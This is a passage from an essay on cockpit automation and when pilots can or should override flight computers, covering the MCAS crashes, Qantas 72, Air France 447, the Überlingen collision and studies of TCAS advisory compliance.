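The Ethiopian crew found the cutout switches quickly, contrary to the usual explanation that only the first crew found them. The first crew had kept the aircraft close to trim before using the switches to disconnect the motor, so they could manage with the wheel, and the override saved the flight. The Ethiopian crew used the same override when the aircraft was badly out of trim and accelerating, which left it in a state from which they could not easily recover.

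Pilots on the two Lion Air flights had no description of MCAS in their manuals, but better information might not have been enough. The Ethiopian crash came four months after the FAA had ordered airlines to add a warning about repeated nose-down trim and an instruction to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. The order noted that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the column forces before cutting out the motor, but did not require them to.

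Investigators disagree about how much blame the crew deserves. The Ethiopian bureau, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gave MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs as the probable cause and called its activation "unrecoverable". The NTSB accepted that MCAS was a cause but said that a crew following the existing procedures could have recovered. The NTSB also attributed the false reading to an object, most likely a bird, that tore off the sensor's vane, while the Ethiopian bureau pointed to earlier electrical faults that a bird could not explain.

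The NTSB is probably right that recovery was possible, at least early on, and that leaving the engines near take-off power made the situation much worse. But the design required a lot of the crew. To avoid a crash that would kill everyone on board, they had to trim fully, reduce power and then use the right switches, all within a minute or so and with a stall warning going off. The Indonesian investigators likewise did not blame one factor alone. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in their final report.

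### How fast Boeing expected pilots to react

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. Its safety analysis classed this hazard, in normal flight, as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", which meant that it might reduce control or increase the crew's workload.

The rating depended on how pilots would respond. The NTSB reported that Boeing assumed they would readily recognise the unwanted movement, counter it with the ordinary controls, trim away the extra force immediately and, if the movement continued, follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions. Boeing also tested them in a simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause such a movement in real life. The test pilots therefore felt a heavier column and saw the trim wheel turn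 and the nose drop, but they did not experience the stick shaker and the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes that the airline crews faced.

A Boeing design document, which a US House committee later made public, gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds and said that taking longer than ten could be catastrophic. The captain of Lion Air 610 first used the trim switches about 11 seconds after MCAS began to move the stabiliser, and the Ethiopian Airlines captain after about 14, though either may have pulled on the column sooner. These times are not unusual, since the private pilots in Beringer and Harris's runaway-trim test were about as slow.

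The assumption also affected the design of the automation. If pilots nearly always correct an error, the error isn't very dangerous, and a system that makes it can rely on one sensor. In the earlier inequality, Boeing's high estimate of *d*, the chance that the crew recovers, justified accepting a higher *a*, the chance that the automation goes wrong. If a designer expects crews to recover 99% of the time but they recover only one time in three, 67% of failures end in a crash rather than 1%, and the design is 67 times as dangerous as its safety analysis implies. Three flights are far too few to estimate the true rate, but one recovery in three would be unlikely if the rate were near 99%.

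The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert a fault might set off when predicting how pilots will respond, and it wanted the FAA to develop validated methods for checking those predictions. It also called for systems that show crews what to do first when they face several alerts.

### The redesign and the rules

Boeing changed MCAS so that it activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and can never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the column. The FAA required the new software before the MAX could return to service in late 2020.

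Comparing two sensors shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the only safe response is for the system to do nothing. That is acceptable for MCAS because an airliner in normal service should rarely need it. The third change matters most for override because pilots can now keep control by pulling back, their most instinctive response, without having to diagnose the fault or find the right switches.

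US rules have also changed. In 2020 Congress told the FAA to require manufacturers that significantly modify an existing airliner to account for realistic pilot response times in their safety assessments. Since September 2024, the main federal rule on aircraft systems has expressly forbidden designs in which a single failure can be catastrophic, a principle previously set out in guidance.

The 2024 rule would not automatically have prohibited the original MCAS, because Boeing had not classed the failure as catastrophic. The rule helps only if the manufacturer first correctly judges what pilots will do. The old rules already required that pilots be able to counter such a failure "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength", but the Ethiopian Airlines pilots pulled on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes.

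### Qantas 72: a limit the pilots could not override

The MAX pilots could in principle overrule the computer at any time, but the crew of Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, briefly could not. On 7 October 2008, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia, one of its three air-data units began sending false spikes in its data. Two minutes later, the flight computers responded to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by pitching the aircraft down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011) by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

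The ATSB found that the other two units were working correctly throughout. The flight computers compared all three and had a filter to remove spikes. When one value jumped away from the others, a computer kept using the last good figure for 1.2 seconds, by which time a single spike would be over, and then went back to live data. The ATSB explained, in a passage quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, that the filter could fail if there were several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The second spike arrived just as the computer returned to live data, and the computer used the false value. The aircraft's stall protection then lowered the nose, although the aircraft was not stalling.

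The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Ignoring that input would have been right in a real stall. The controls worked normally again once the false value passed. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

FlightGlobal reported that the command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members but killed no one.

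The ATSB knew of two other flights on which a data unit had failed similarly, but neither aircraft had pitched down. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the bureau's finding that Qantas 72 was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus redesigned the filter, but investigators never found out what had triggered the spikes.

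### The A320 fault of October 2025

A more recent upset led Airbus to recall much of the world's A320 fleet. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. According to the NTSB's account, reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries.

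The French accident bureau's notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, describes an uncontrolled pitch-down of four to five seconds. The autopilot then corrected it, so the pilots did not have to recover the aircraft themselves. They diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble. The diversion was a sensible precaution because the pilots could not know whether the fault would recur, but it came too late to prevent the injuries.

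The suspected source was one of the A320's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilot or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. In its report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*, JetBlue blamed the second ELAC, which mechanics replaced. The French bureau thought the pitch-down probably occurred while control was switching from one ELAC to the other.

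On 28 November Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. A high-energy particle that strikes a memory chip can change a stored number, and flight software is supposed to catch such errors. European and American regulators issued emergency orders the same day. Business Insider reported that the recall covered some 6,000 aircraft. Most could be fixed in a few hours by reverting to an earlier version of the ELAC software, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

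The cause was still provisional in August 2026, when the NTSB's investigation remained open. The agency's published account describes the ELAC software design only as "a possible contributing factor" and does not mention solar radiation. If data were corrupted, it happened inside the computer rather than in a sensor, so comparing more sensors would not have helped.

The pilots' ability to override the computers made little difference to the injuries on the Qantas and JetBlue flights, because the upsets were too short. The Qantas command lasted less than three seconds, the time FAA guidance allows pilots to act on a malfunction they have already recognised. Seat belts would have prevented many of the injuries, but only better software could have prevented all of them.

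### Should pilots be able to exceed the limits?

The 737 MAX pilots could legally and physically override MCAS throughout, because it was not a hard limit, yet people often cite the MAX as a reason not to let computers overrule pilots. The Qantas 72 pilots did face a hard limit and could do nothing for about two seconds, but everyone survived. Pilots' formal authority evidently matters less than how difficult it is to use and how much damage the computer can do before they use it.

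The best argument for limits that pilots can push through is that software can't always detect false data. Airbus aircraft drop their protections only when they detect a sensor failure. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at nearly the same angle during the climb out of Bilbao, so the flight computers rejected the correct reading from the third. The stall protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent, and they had to keep holding the stick back to stay level. They eventually removed the protection by switching off one of the air-data units, with advice from engineers on the ground.

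Unlike the Qantas upset, this one lasted for minutes. The pilots had time to see that the aircraft was flying normally and the computer was wrong, so a limit they could override would have been useful. If the false data had continued, and the crew had been unable to hold the nose up or bypass the protection, they might have lost the aircraft.

Defenders of hard limits can answer that such cases are very rare, while manual-handling errors featured in most of the accidents that the working group on flight-deck automation reviewed. A startled pilot who pulls too hard will also pull through a soft limit. The design flaw behind the Qantas upset had caused one known pitch-down, and no deaths, in the 28 million flight hours before the final report. If hard limits prevented even one fatal stall that a soft limit would have allowed in those hours, they were worth having despite the flaw.

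Nobody knows whether they did, and a soft limit with a heavy stick and a loud warning would prevent many of the same stalls. A fair comparison would be between the few pilots who would wrongly push through a soft limit and the few who would be right to, but no published accident figures separate these groups.

Designers can also limit the computer as well as the pilot, which makes the choice less stark. The redesigned MCAS still acts without the pilots' approval, but they can always overpower it with the control column. After the Lufthansa flight, European regulators ordered a procedure for A320-family crews to switch off air-data units if the nose drops and the stick won't stop it. This lets pilots remove a hard limit when the data are bad, without letting a frightened pilot stall the aircraft simply by pulling back on the stick. But they must recognise the problem and remember the procedure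 while the aircraft is descending, which is the same kind of demand that Boeing made of the MAX crews.

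## Air France 447: when automation hands control to an unprepared crew

Flight computers can also respond to false data by returning control to the pilots. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic because the airspeed readings no longer agreed. The aircraft still flew normally, and two qualified pilots were at the controls. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

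The automation disconnected because it detected that its own data were bad, so neither the pilots nor the computers had overruled the other. Designers generally want this, because a computer that keeps acting on false data can do what MCAS did. But disconnecting is safe only if the crew can take over, and this crew had to do so without warning, at night, in cloud, and with the same bad speed readings.

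### From level flight to the edge of a stall in 46 seconds

An airliner measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. The French accident bureau, the BEA, concluded in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes on Flight 447. If crystals enter a probe faster than its heater can melt them, the measured pressure drops and the indicated speed falls sharply, usually for a minute or two.

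The captain had recently left the cockpit to rest. One co-pilot was flying from the right seat, and a more experienced one was monitoring from the left. At 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, and the autothrust disconnected soon after. The flight computers also switched from normal law to a form of alternate law without stall protection.

A gust rolled the aircraft to the right. The flying co-pilot corrected by moving the stick left and right, almost from stop to stop. He also pulled back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees in about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute, which it could do at that height only by losing speed. According to a later BEA simulation, if he had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude would hardly have changed.

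The flying co-pilot may have pulled back on the stick because of a false altitude reading. The A330's computers use speed to correct the altitude reading, so when the indicated speed dropped sharply, the altitude on his display fell by about 330 feet. He may have been trying to climb back to a level that the aircraft had barely left.

Both pilots soon noticed that something was wrong with their speed readings, and the monitoring co-pilot told the other several times to descend. The flying co-pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The left-hand speed reading became valid again after 29 seconds, by which time the aircraft had lost about 50 knots. The right-hand reading took longer to recover because the monitoring co-pilot, apparently trying to help, had switched it to another source that was still wrong.

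At 2:10:51 the stall warning, which had sounded briefly twice just after the autopilot disconnected, came on and stayed on, but neither pilot ever mentioned it. The co-pilot flying the aircraft selected full power and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet, 3,000 feet above its cruising level, and began to fall.

The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and stopped at about the time the captain came back into the cockpit. By then the angle of attack was over 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The warning depends on the angle-of-attack sensors, which the computers ignore when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, to prevent false alarms. The warning stopped because the stall was so deep that the measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots.

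As a result, the correct response set off the stall warning. When the flying co-pilot pushed the stick forward, the sensor readings became valid and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he seems to have reacted by pulling back, and the warning stopped. The captain, who had missed the start of the stall, heard the warning only intermittently and did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the water at 2:14:28 with its nose still 16 degrees up.

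### Why nobody recognised the stall

Bainbridge's 1983 argument about unprepared operators fits the first few seconds well. She wrote that an experienced operator makes a change smoothly and with few actions, while one who is out of practice may make the process oscillate. The operator then can't easily tell whether a fault or clumsy control is causing the swings. The BEA found that after the first gust, the flying co-pilot's inputs caused the rolling. Stopping it took attention he needed for the aircraft's pitch.

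Bainbridge's other main point, that people are poor at watching reliable machines, explains less of this accident, since an alarm sounded as soon as the autopilot disconnected. But the crew still had to find out why it had disconnected. Bainbridge thought automatic systems "should fail obviously", and the A330's autopilot did so only in part. The flight computers' check for blocked probes worked, but the pilots got no message that their speed readings were unreliable. Instead, the monitoring co-pilot read out a list of consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust.

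Those messages may have done more harm than good. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath (1980) in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

The co-pilots also had trouble monitoring each other. On an A330, one pilot can't easily see what the other is doing with the sidestick, and at night in cloud they couldn't see a horizon that would have shown the nose rising. The monitoring co-pilot noticed the climb on his instruments but went back to diagnosing the fault.

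Mode confusion, in which a pilot misunderstands what the automation is doing, probably contributed to the accident. The monitoring co-pilot read out the change to alternate law, but the BEA thought the flying co-pilot might not have understood what the change meant. If he still believed that the aircraft could not stall, the stall warning would have made no sense to him.

The flight director was the other source of confusion. It displays crossbars that show the pilot which way to steer. The crossbars disappeared when the measured airspeeds disagreed and came back by themselves whenever two of them agreed, which made the crossbars look trustworthy. But they soon came back in a different mode, which guided the pilot to climb, at first at 6,000 feet per minute and later at 1,400, instead of holding the cruising altitude. Only the mode label on the display showed the change. The BEA considered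 it likely that the co-pilot flying the aircraft tried to follow the crossbars, which directed him to raise the nose while the stall warning meant he should lower it.

He also seems to have feared that the aircraft was flying too fast. Pilots learn that flying too fast at high altitude is dangerous, and they may mistake the shaking of a stall for a sign of it. About 50 seconds after the continuous warning began, he said he had the impression "we have speed", reduced power and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

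Finally, the pilots may not have taken in the stall warning. The BEA cites experiments in which people under heavy workload ignored warning sounds, particularly when the sounds conflicted with what they saw. Another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began.

### What surprise does to trained pilots

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of surprise directly. Such a test is useful because almost any mistake can easily be attributed to shock after an accident. They distinguish surprise, a mismatch between events and expectations, from startle, a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening. A surprised pilot must first work out what is happening, which takes effort and is harder under stress.

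Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours, practised eight recoveries in a moving simulator, four of them from stalls. Each then faced the same unpractised stall twice. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator trimmed the nose up without the pilots' knowledge. In one trial the pilots knew a stall was coming. In the other they believed they had moved on to an experiment about spatial disorientation, and the stall began while they were looking away from the instruments to rate how sick they felt. Half the pilots had the surprise trial first.

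| Recovery step | Pilots who met it, stall expected (of 20) | Pilots who met it, surprise stall (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect automatic thrust first | 11 | 6 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Push down enough to prevent further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Use trim to help lower the nose | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen pilots met fewer of the criteria when surprised than when not, and none met more. The average response time rose from 2.0 seconds to 4.1, though some of that delay came from looking away. All the pilots recovered, losing about 1,700 feet on average when surprised and 1,500 when not.

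The pilots had practised stalls minutes earlier, so the experiment probably understates the problem in that respect. They also reported little more anxiety in the surprise trial, whereas a real stall over the ocean would frighten most people. However, many of them missed steps even when they expected the stall, and Landman and colleagues accept that thorough training might protect pilots from the effect. The result still undermines the assumption that a pilot who can perform a recovery on request will also perform it when needed.

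### Do pilots forget how to fly?

Many people took Air France 447 as evidence that automation had left pilots unable to fly by hand. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* by putting 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They flew some tasks with the autopilot, some by hand, and some by hand with the flight director also off. The researchers introduced failures and counted the tasks on which a pilot strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course.

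The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up well, even among those who said they rarely practised. Cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, had held up less well. Casner told Inside Science that hand-eye skills are like riding a bike and "tend to stick around", while cognitive skills require a person to stop and think.

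*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an instrument approach flown by hand without a flight director, and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor skills. This is compatible with Casner and colleagues' findings if pilots lose some precision but seldom enough to cause the significant deviations that Casner's team counted. Bainbridge also expected the finer parts of a manual skill to fade most.

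The loss of reasoning skill matters more for Flight 447. The crew needed to work out from pitch, power and altitude that the aircraft was losing speed, and then believe the stall warning. Forgetting was just part of their problem. The two co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, during basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they first qualified on the A320. They had little or no experience of flying by hand at cruising altitude. At that height, an A330's normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that triggers the stall warning.

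### Thirteen crews who came through safely

Most crews who lost their speed readings in this way came through safely. The BEA reviewed 13 earlier cases on the A330 and A340. The autopilot disconnected in every case, and the stall warning sounded in nine. Apart from some deliberate descents of up to 3,500 feet, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude. None of the aircraft left its safe range of flight, and all the crews eventually got the autopilot back.

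The 13 safe flights are good evidence that an ordinary crew would usually survive the failure, but weaker evidence that relying on the crew was safe enough. If one such event in five ended in a crash, 13 in a row would still end safely about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The true crash rate is probably much lower, since the BEA knew of other cases that it lacked the information to study. But even one crash per hundred events would be far too many for a fault that had already happened more than a dozen times.

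The BEA also found no sign that any of the 13 crews had carried out Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed, in which the pilots switch off the autopilot, flight directors and automatic thrust and then set a known pitch and power. Four crews did not correctly identify the problem. The crews mostly kept the aircraft steady until the ice cleared. In interviews and reports from a partly overlapping set of 17 events, many crews said they had heard the stall warning and thought it inconsistent with the situation.

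*The ironies of human factors* (2025), an essay that builds on Bainbridge, argues that few procedures or automated systems would work without variability in human performance. The 13 flights are a fair example, because their crews managed without the procedure. But variability can also make things worse. When the probes iced up on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up, one as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, and they responded by pushing down so hard that the load briefly fell below zero g. They recovered with altitude changes of less than 600 feet.

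Airbus, Air France and the regulators had exchanged a lot of information about icing before the accident, and some probes had been replaced. They thought the procedure covered the remaining risk. Since the earlier flights had ended safely, nobody analysed why crews were not following it. Boeing later made a similar mistake in its safety analysis of MCAS, where it relied on a pilot response without checking it under realistic conditions.

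### Training and design since the accident

All three pilots of Flight 447 had practised a loss of speed readings in a simulator within the previous six months. But the exercise was at low altitude and without the flood of failure messages, and Air France pilots told the BEA that it involved little or no surprise. The BEA called for more training in manual flying at high altitude, in stalls, and in coping with surprise.

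Regulators have changed their stall guidance and training, partly because of other stall accidents, such as the Colgan Air crash near Buffalo in February 2009. The FAA's 2015 guidance tells pilots to disconnect the automation, push the nose down until the signs of a stall stop, level the wings, and only then add thrust as needed. The co-pilot flying Flight 447 began with full power, which at high altitude could not recover the aircraft while the nose stayed up. Since March 2019, the FAA has also required US airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls. Both the FAA and its European counterpart recommend including surprise in stall training.

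Surprise is difficult to teach because pilots tell each other what is in the simulator session. A more promising approach is to vary the exercises so that trainees have to work out each problem themselves. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that a comparison of varied with predictable training had given "very promising" results, though it involved only 20 pilots. Bainbridge had similarly argued that training should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them "to provide intelligence".

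Airlines also teach pilots techniques for managing startle and surprise. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, in *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, interviewed ten people about one such method because detailed accounts from pilots were lacking. Interviews can show whether pilots find a technique useful, but not whether it prevents accidents. Accident records will take a long time to show whether it does, because fatal airliner stalls are so rare. The case for the new training therefore rests mainly on small simulator studies and on the fairly safe assumption that practising a stall is better than never having experienced one at altitude.

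Changes to the aircraft depend less on the crew's state of mind. The BEA questioned whether flight directors should reappear automatically after airspeed readings fail, and suggested it might help if the stall warning kept working at very low measured speeds. It also recommended considering a direct display of the angle of attack and a visual stall warning, since pilots under pressure tend to trust their eyes over their ears.

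Designers could also delay the handover. The safe response to the loss of speed readings was to hold a suitable pitch and power for a minute or so, and a computer can do that without knowing the airspeed. It would also have needed to increase thrust, because the automation had locked the engines at a setting slightly too low for level flight. The pilots could have taken over once they understood the problem. Bainbridge thought that operators might "buy time" with thoroughly practised responses in failures slow enough for a person to handle, but on Flight 447 the aircraft had the attitude data to do this automatically.

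## Collision warnings that pilots may refuse: TCAS from Überlingen to automatic response

The pilots of Air France 447 had to work out the right response themselves. When another aircraft gets too close, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) calculates an avoidance manoeuvre for the pilots and displays it as a resolution advisory. On most airliners the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves, and they can refuse.

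Refusing a TCAS advisory carries an unusual risk because the right manoeuvre depends on what the other aircraft does. A pilot who descends when TCAS advises a climb may be heading towards an aircraft whose own TCAS has advised a descent.

### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

TCAS works without a controller or ground radar. About once a second it sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and successive distances give the closing speed. The software then works as follows:

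1. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. Two airliners meeting head-on at a combined 900 knots cover a quarter of a nautical mile per second, so at 8.75 miles they are 35 seconds apart.
2. If that time is short and the vertical gap is small or closing, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which shows the pilots where to look. At cruising altitude this happens at about 48 seconds.
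3. At about 35 seconds, or less at lower altitudes, it issues a resolution advisory. The software predicts the vertical gap for a climb and for a descent, and picks the direction that gives more room, if possible without crossing the other aircraft's altitude. It then chooses the mildest manoeuvre that gives enough room, such as levelling off or climbing at 1,500 feet per minute.
4. If both aircraft have TCAS, the first to choose a direction transmits it, and the other has to take the opposite one. If they choose the same direction at the same moment, a tie-break based on their transponder addresses makes one of them change.

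The prediction assumes the standard pilot response described in *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* by EUROCONTROL, the organisation that coordinates air traffic across Europe. The pilot starts to act after five seconds and changes the vertical speed with an acceleration of 0.25 g. If the advisory then changes, the pilot has 2.5 seconds to start responding to the new one. From level flight, it takes 3.1 seconds at 0.25 g to reach 1,500 feet per minute, so a pilot who receives a climb advisory 35 seconds before the closest approach and responds this way will have climbed about 700 feet by then. Each extra second of delay reduces the climb by 25 feet.

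Pilots sometimes have good reason to doubt an advisory. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder, and a transponder that reports the wrong altitude can lead to the wrong advice. TCAS also has no information about the altitude to which a controller has cleared an aircraft. If an airliner is climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft, TCAS may advise the crew to level off when they were about to do so anyway.

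### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of the conflict-warning system. The controller noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

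Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out the advisory to climb, but the crew kept descending as the controller had told them to. The controller, whose screen did not show the advisories, repeated the instruction to descend. The two aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet, killing everyone on board.

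The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS or both had relied on the controller. The Tupolev would have passed above the Boeing in the first case and below it in the second. They collided because the crews followed different plans.

The Tupolev crew's decision was a false override, but it was not obviously foolish. Their manual described the controller as the main protection against collision and TCAS as an addition, and German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided over Japan after one crew also followed a controller's instruction instead of TCAS.

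In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre against it. They may decline it if following it would endanger the aircraft. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), stall, wind-shear and ground-proximity warnings also take precedence over TCAS.

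A gap in the TCAS software also affected the Überlingen aircraft. Version 7.0 could reverse an advisory that was not working, but not if the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as can happen when both descend together. Version 7.1 detects when one aircraft is not complying and reverses the advisory to the other, if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the closest approach.

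Version 7.1 also replaced the spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". The old wording always meant that the pilot should reduce the rate of climb or descent, but many pilots increased it.

### How often pilots comply

Aircraft transmit their advisories to radar stations on the ground, so researchers can compare each advisory with what the aircraft did next. Michalski and Drozdowski did this for 12 months of flights over the busiest part of Europe in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022). The data covered more than nine million flight hours and 1,256 first advisories, of which they examined the 1,176 that lasted at least eight seconds. They could not assess compliance in 144 of these because the radar messages left out the vertical speed limits pilots had to observe.

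They graded the rest in two ways. Method A checks whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds, whatever it was doing beforehand, which can be unfair. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS advises it to level off. If the pilot responds exactly as the software assumes, the aircraft has had only three seconds of acceleration by the eight-second mark, which reduces its climb by about 1,450 feet per minute. It is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, which Method A can count as a response in the opposite direction.

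Method B allows for the five-second reaction and the 0.25 g acceleration, and counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction. It also allows for an error of 300 feet per minute in the radar data. If an aircraft descending at 1,000 feet per minute receives a climb advisory, Method B requires it to be climbing at only about 150 feet per minute after eight seconds, compared with about 1,200 under Method A.

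| First advisory, after 8 seconds | Number graded | Followed, Method A | Followed, Method B | Opposite, Method A | Opposite, Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 30% | 18% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 34% | 6% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 63% | 42% | under 1% |
| All three | 1,029 | 38% | 55% | 34% | 1% |

The choice of method explains most of the disagreement between published figures. The first edition of the study used only Method A. In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski (2020) therefore reported that pilots had followed 38% of advisories. FlightGlobal repeated that figure and the finding that a third of responses went in the opposite direction. It also reported that international pilots' and controllers' associations found the trend "alarming". Under Method B, nearly all those opposite responses came from aircraft that had not yet finished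 levelling off.

Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* gives a third figure, 58.7%, and attributes it to the same study. This appears to be the Method B result for airlines and cargo operators alone, since combining those two groups gives almost exactly that number. The overall figure is lower, at 55%, because it also includes business jets (40%) and military and other flights (41%).

Method B is the better test of whether a pilot responded properly, and EUROCONTROL now uses it in the tool it offers airlines for checking their own crews. The two methods nearly agree by 12 seconds (55% for Method A and 54% for Method B), so the estimate that pilots correctly follow a little over half of advisories is fairly robust. The radar data predate October 2020, so compliance may have changed since.

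"Not followed" covers both clumsy flying and refusal. Under Method B, another 31% of pilots moved the aircraft in the right direction but too slowly or not far enough. About 10% made no measurable response or moved the wrong way, and for climb and descend advisories that share was 27%. Pilots in level flight responded worst. Of the 38 who received a climb or descend advisory, only two followed it properly and 24 made no measurable response.

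### Does refusing make a collision more likely?

Michalski and Drozdowski compared the vertical gaps between aircraft when pilots did and did not follow advisories, using encounters in which the aircraft passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. When pilots followed a climb advisory, the average gap was 625 feet, compared with 297 feet when they did not respond. For descend advisories, the averages were 393 and 250 feet. The one pilot who moved against a descend advisory passed the other aircraft with a vertical gap of 69 feet.

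The results are in the expected direction, but only two pilots in this group followed a climb advisory and only five followed a descend advisory. The comparison also excludes encounters that ended with a gap of more than 1,000 feet, which may include the most successful responses. The pattern disappears for level-off advisories, probably because many of those aircraft were going to level off 1,000 feet apart anyway.

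Most refusals could not have repeated what happened at Überlingen, because in 84% of encounters only one of the two aircraft received an advisory. Refusing it did not disrupt coordinated manoeuvres, though the pilot still gave up the extra separation that TCAS would have provided.

Radar is also an imprecise way to time a response of a few seconds. The tracking system updated every four seconds, and the messages did not record exactly when an advisory began. An "eight-second" check may therefore come up to about 11 seconds after the pilot first heard the advisory, so some slow responses may be counted as prompt. The tracking software can also lag behind a real change in vertical speed, which makes prompt responses look slow. Recordings from the aircraft would be better, but airlines rarely share them.

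Above all, radar can't show why a pilot did not comply. EUROCONTROL asked pilots why in an online survey, and 3,800 responded. Of those who had received an advisory in the previous five years, 15% said they had at least once been unable to follow one or had not followed it precisely. EUROCONTROL estimated from the answers that pilots had not followed about 11% of advisories. This is close to the 10% in the radar data who did nothing or moved the wrong way, though the survey's definition was broader. Pilots may also not realise that their response was too weak.

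The most common reason, given by 45% of the pilots who gave one, was that they could see the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye. Another 15% said the advisory had ended before they could act, and 11% said they were close to the ground. Only five pilots cited a conflicting instruction from a controller.

Pilots can be wrong to refuse a TCAS advisory even in what looks like the best case for letting them decide, when they can see the traffic and so have information that TCAS lacks. It is hard to judge another aircraft's path by eye, and the one in view may not be the one that triggered the advisory. In one incident that EUROCONTROL describes, the crew of a BAe 125 business jet on approach could see a small Cessna ahead. They ignored an advisory to climb and kept descending, without realising that the Cessna was descending too. TCAS reversed its advice after 13 seconds, and the aircraft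 passed at the same altitude, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Following the first advisory would have put more than 250 feet between them. The Cessna's pilot did not see the jet until the last moment.

Good visibility also explains only some of the refusals. In the survey, 46% of the advisories that pilots did not follow came below 3,000 feet, where pilots often fly by eye, compared with 13% of those they followed. But the radar study also found poor compliance above 29,000 feet, where only four of 28 climb advisories met the strict Method A standard.

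Some crews have lost the protection before an encounter begins. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, 0.6% flew for at least five minutes with TCAS set to give traffic advisories only, probably by mistake in most cases. On another 1.4%, TCAS was not working.

### Letting the autopilot respond

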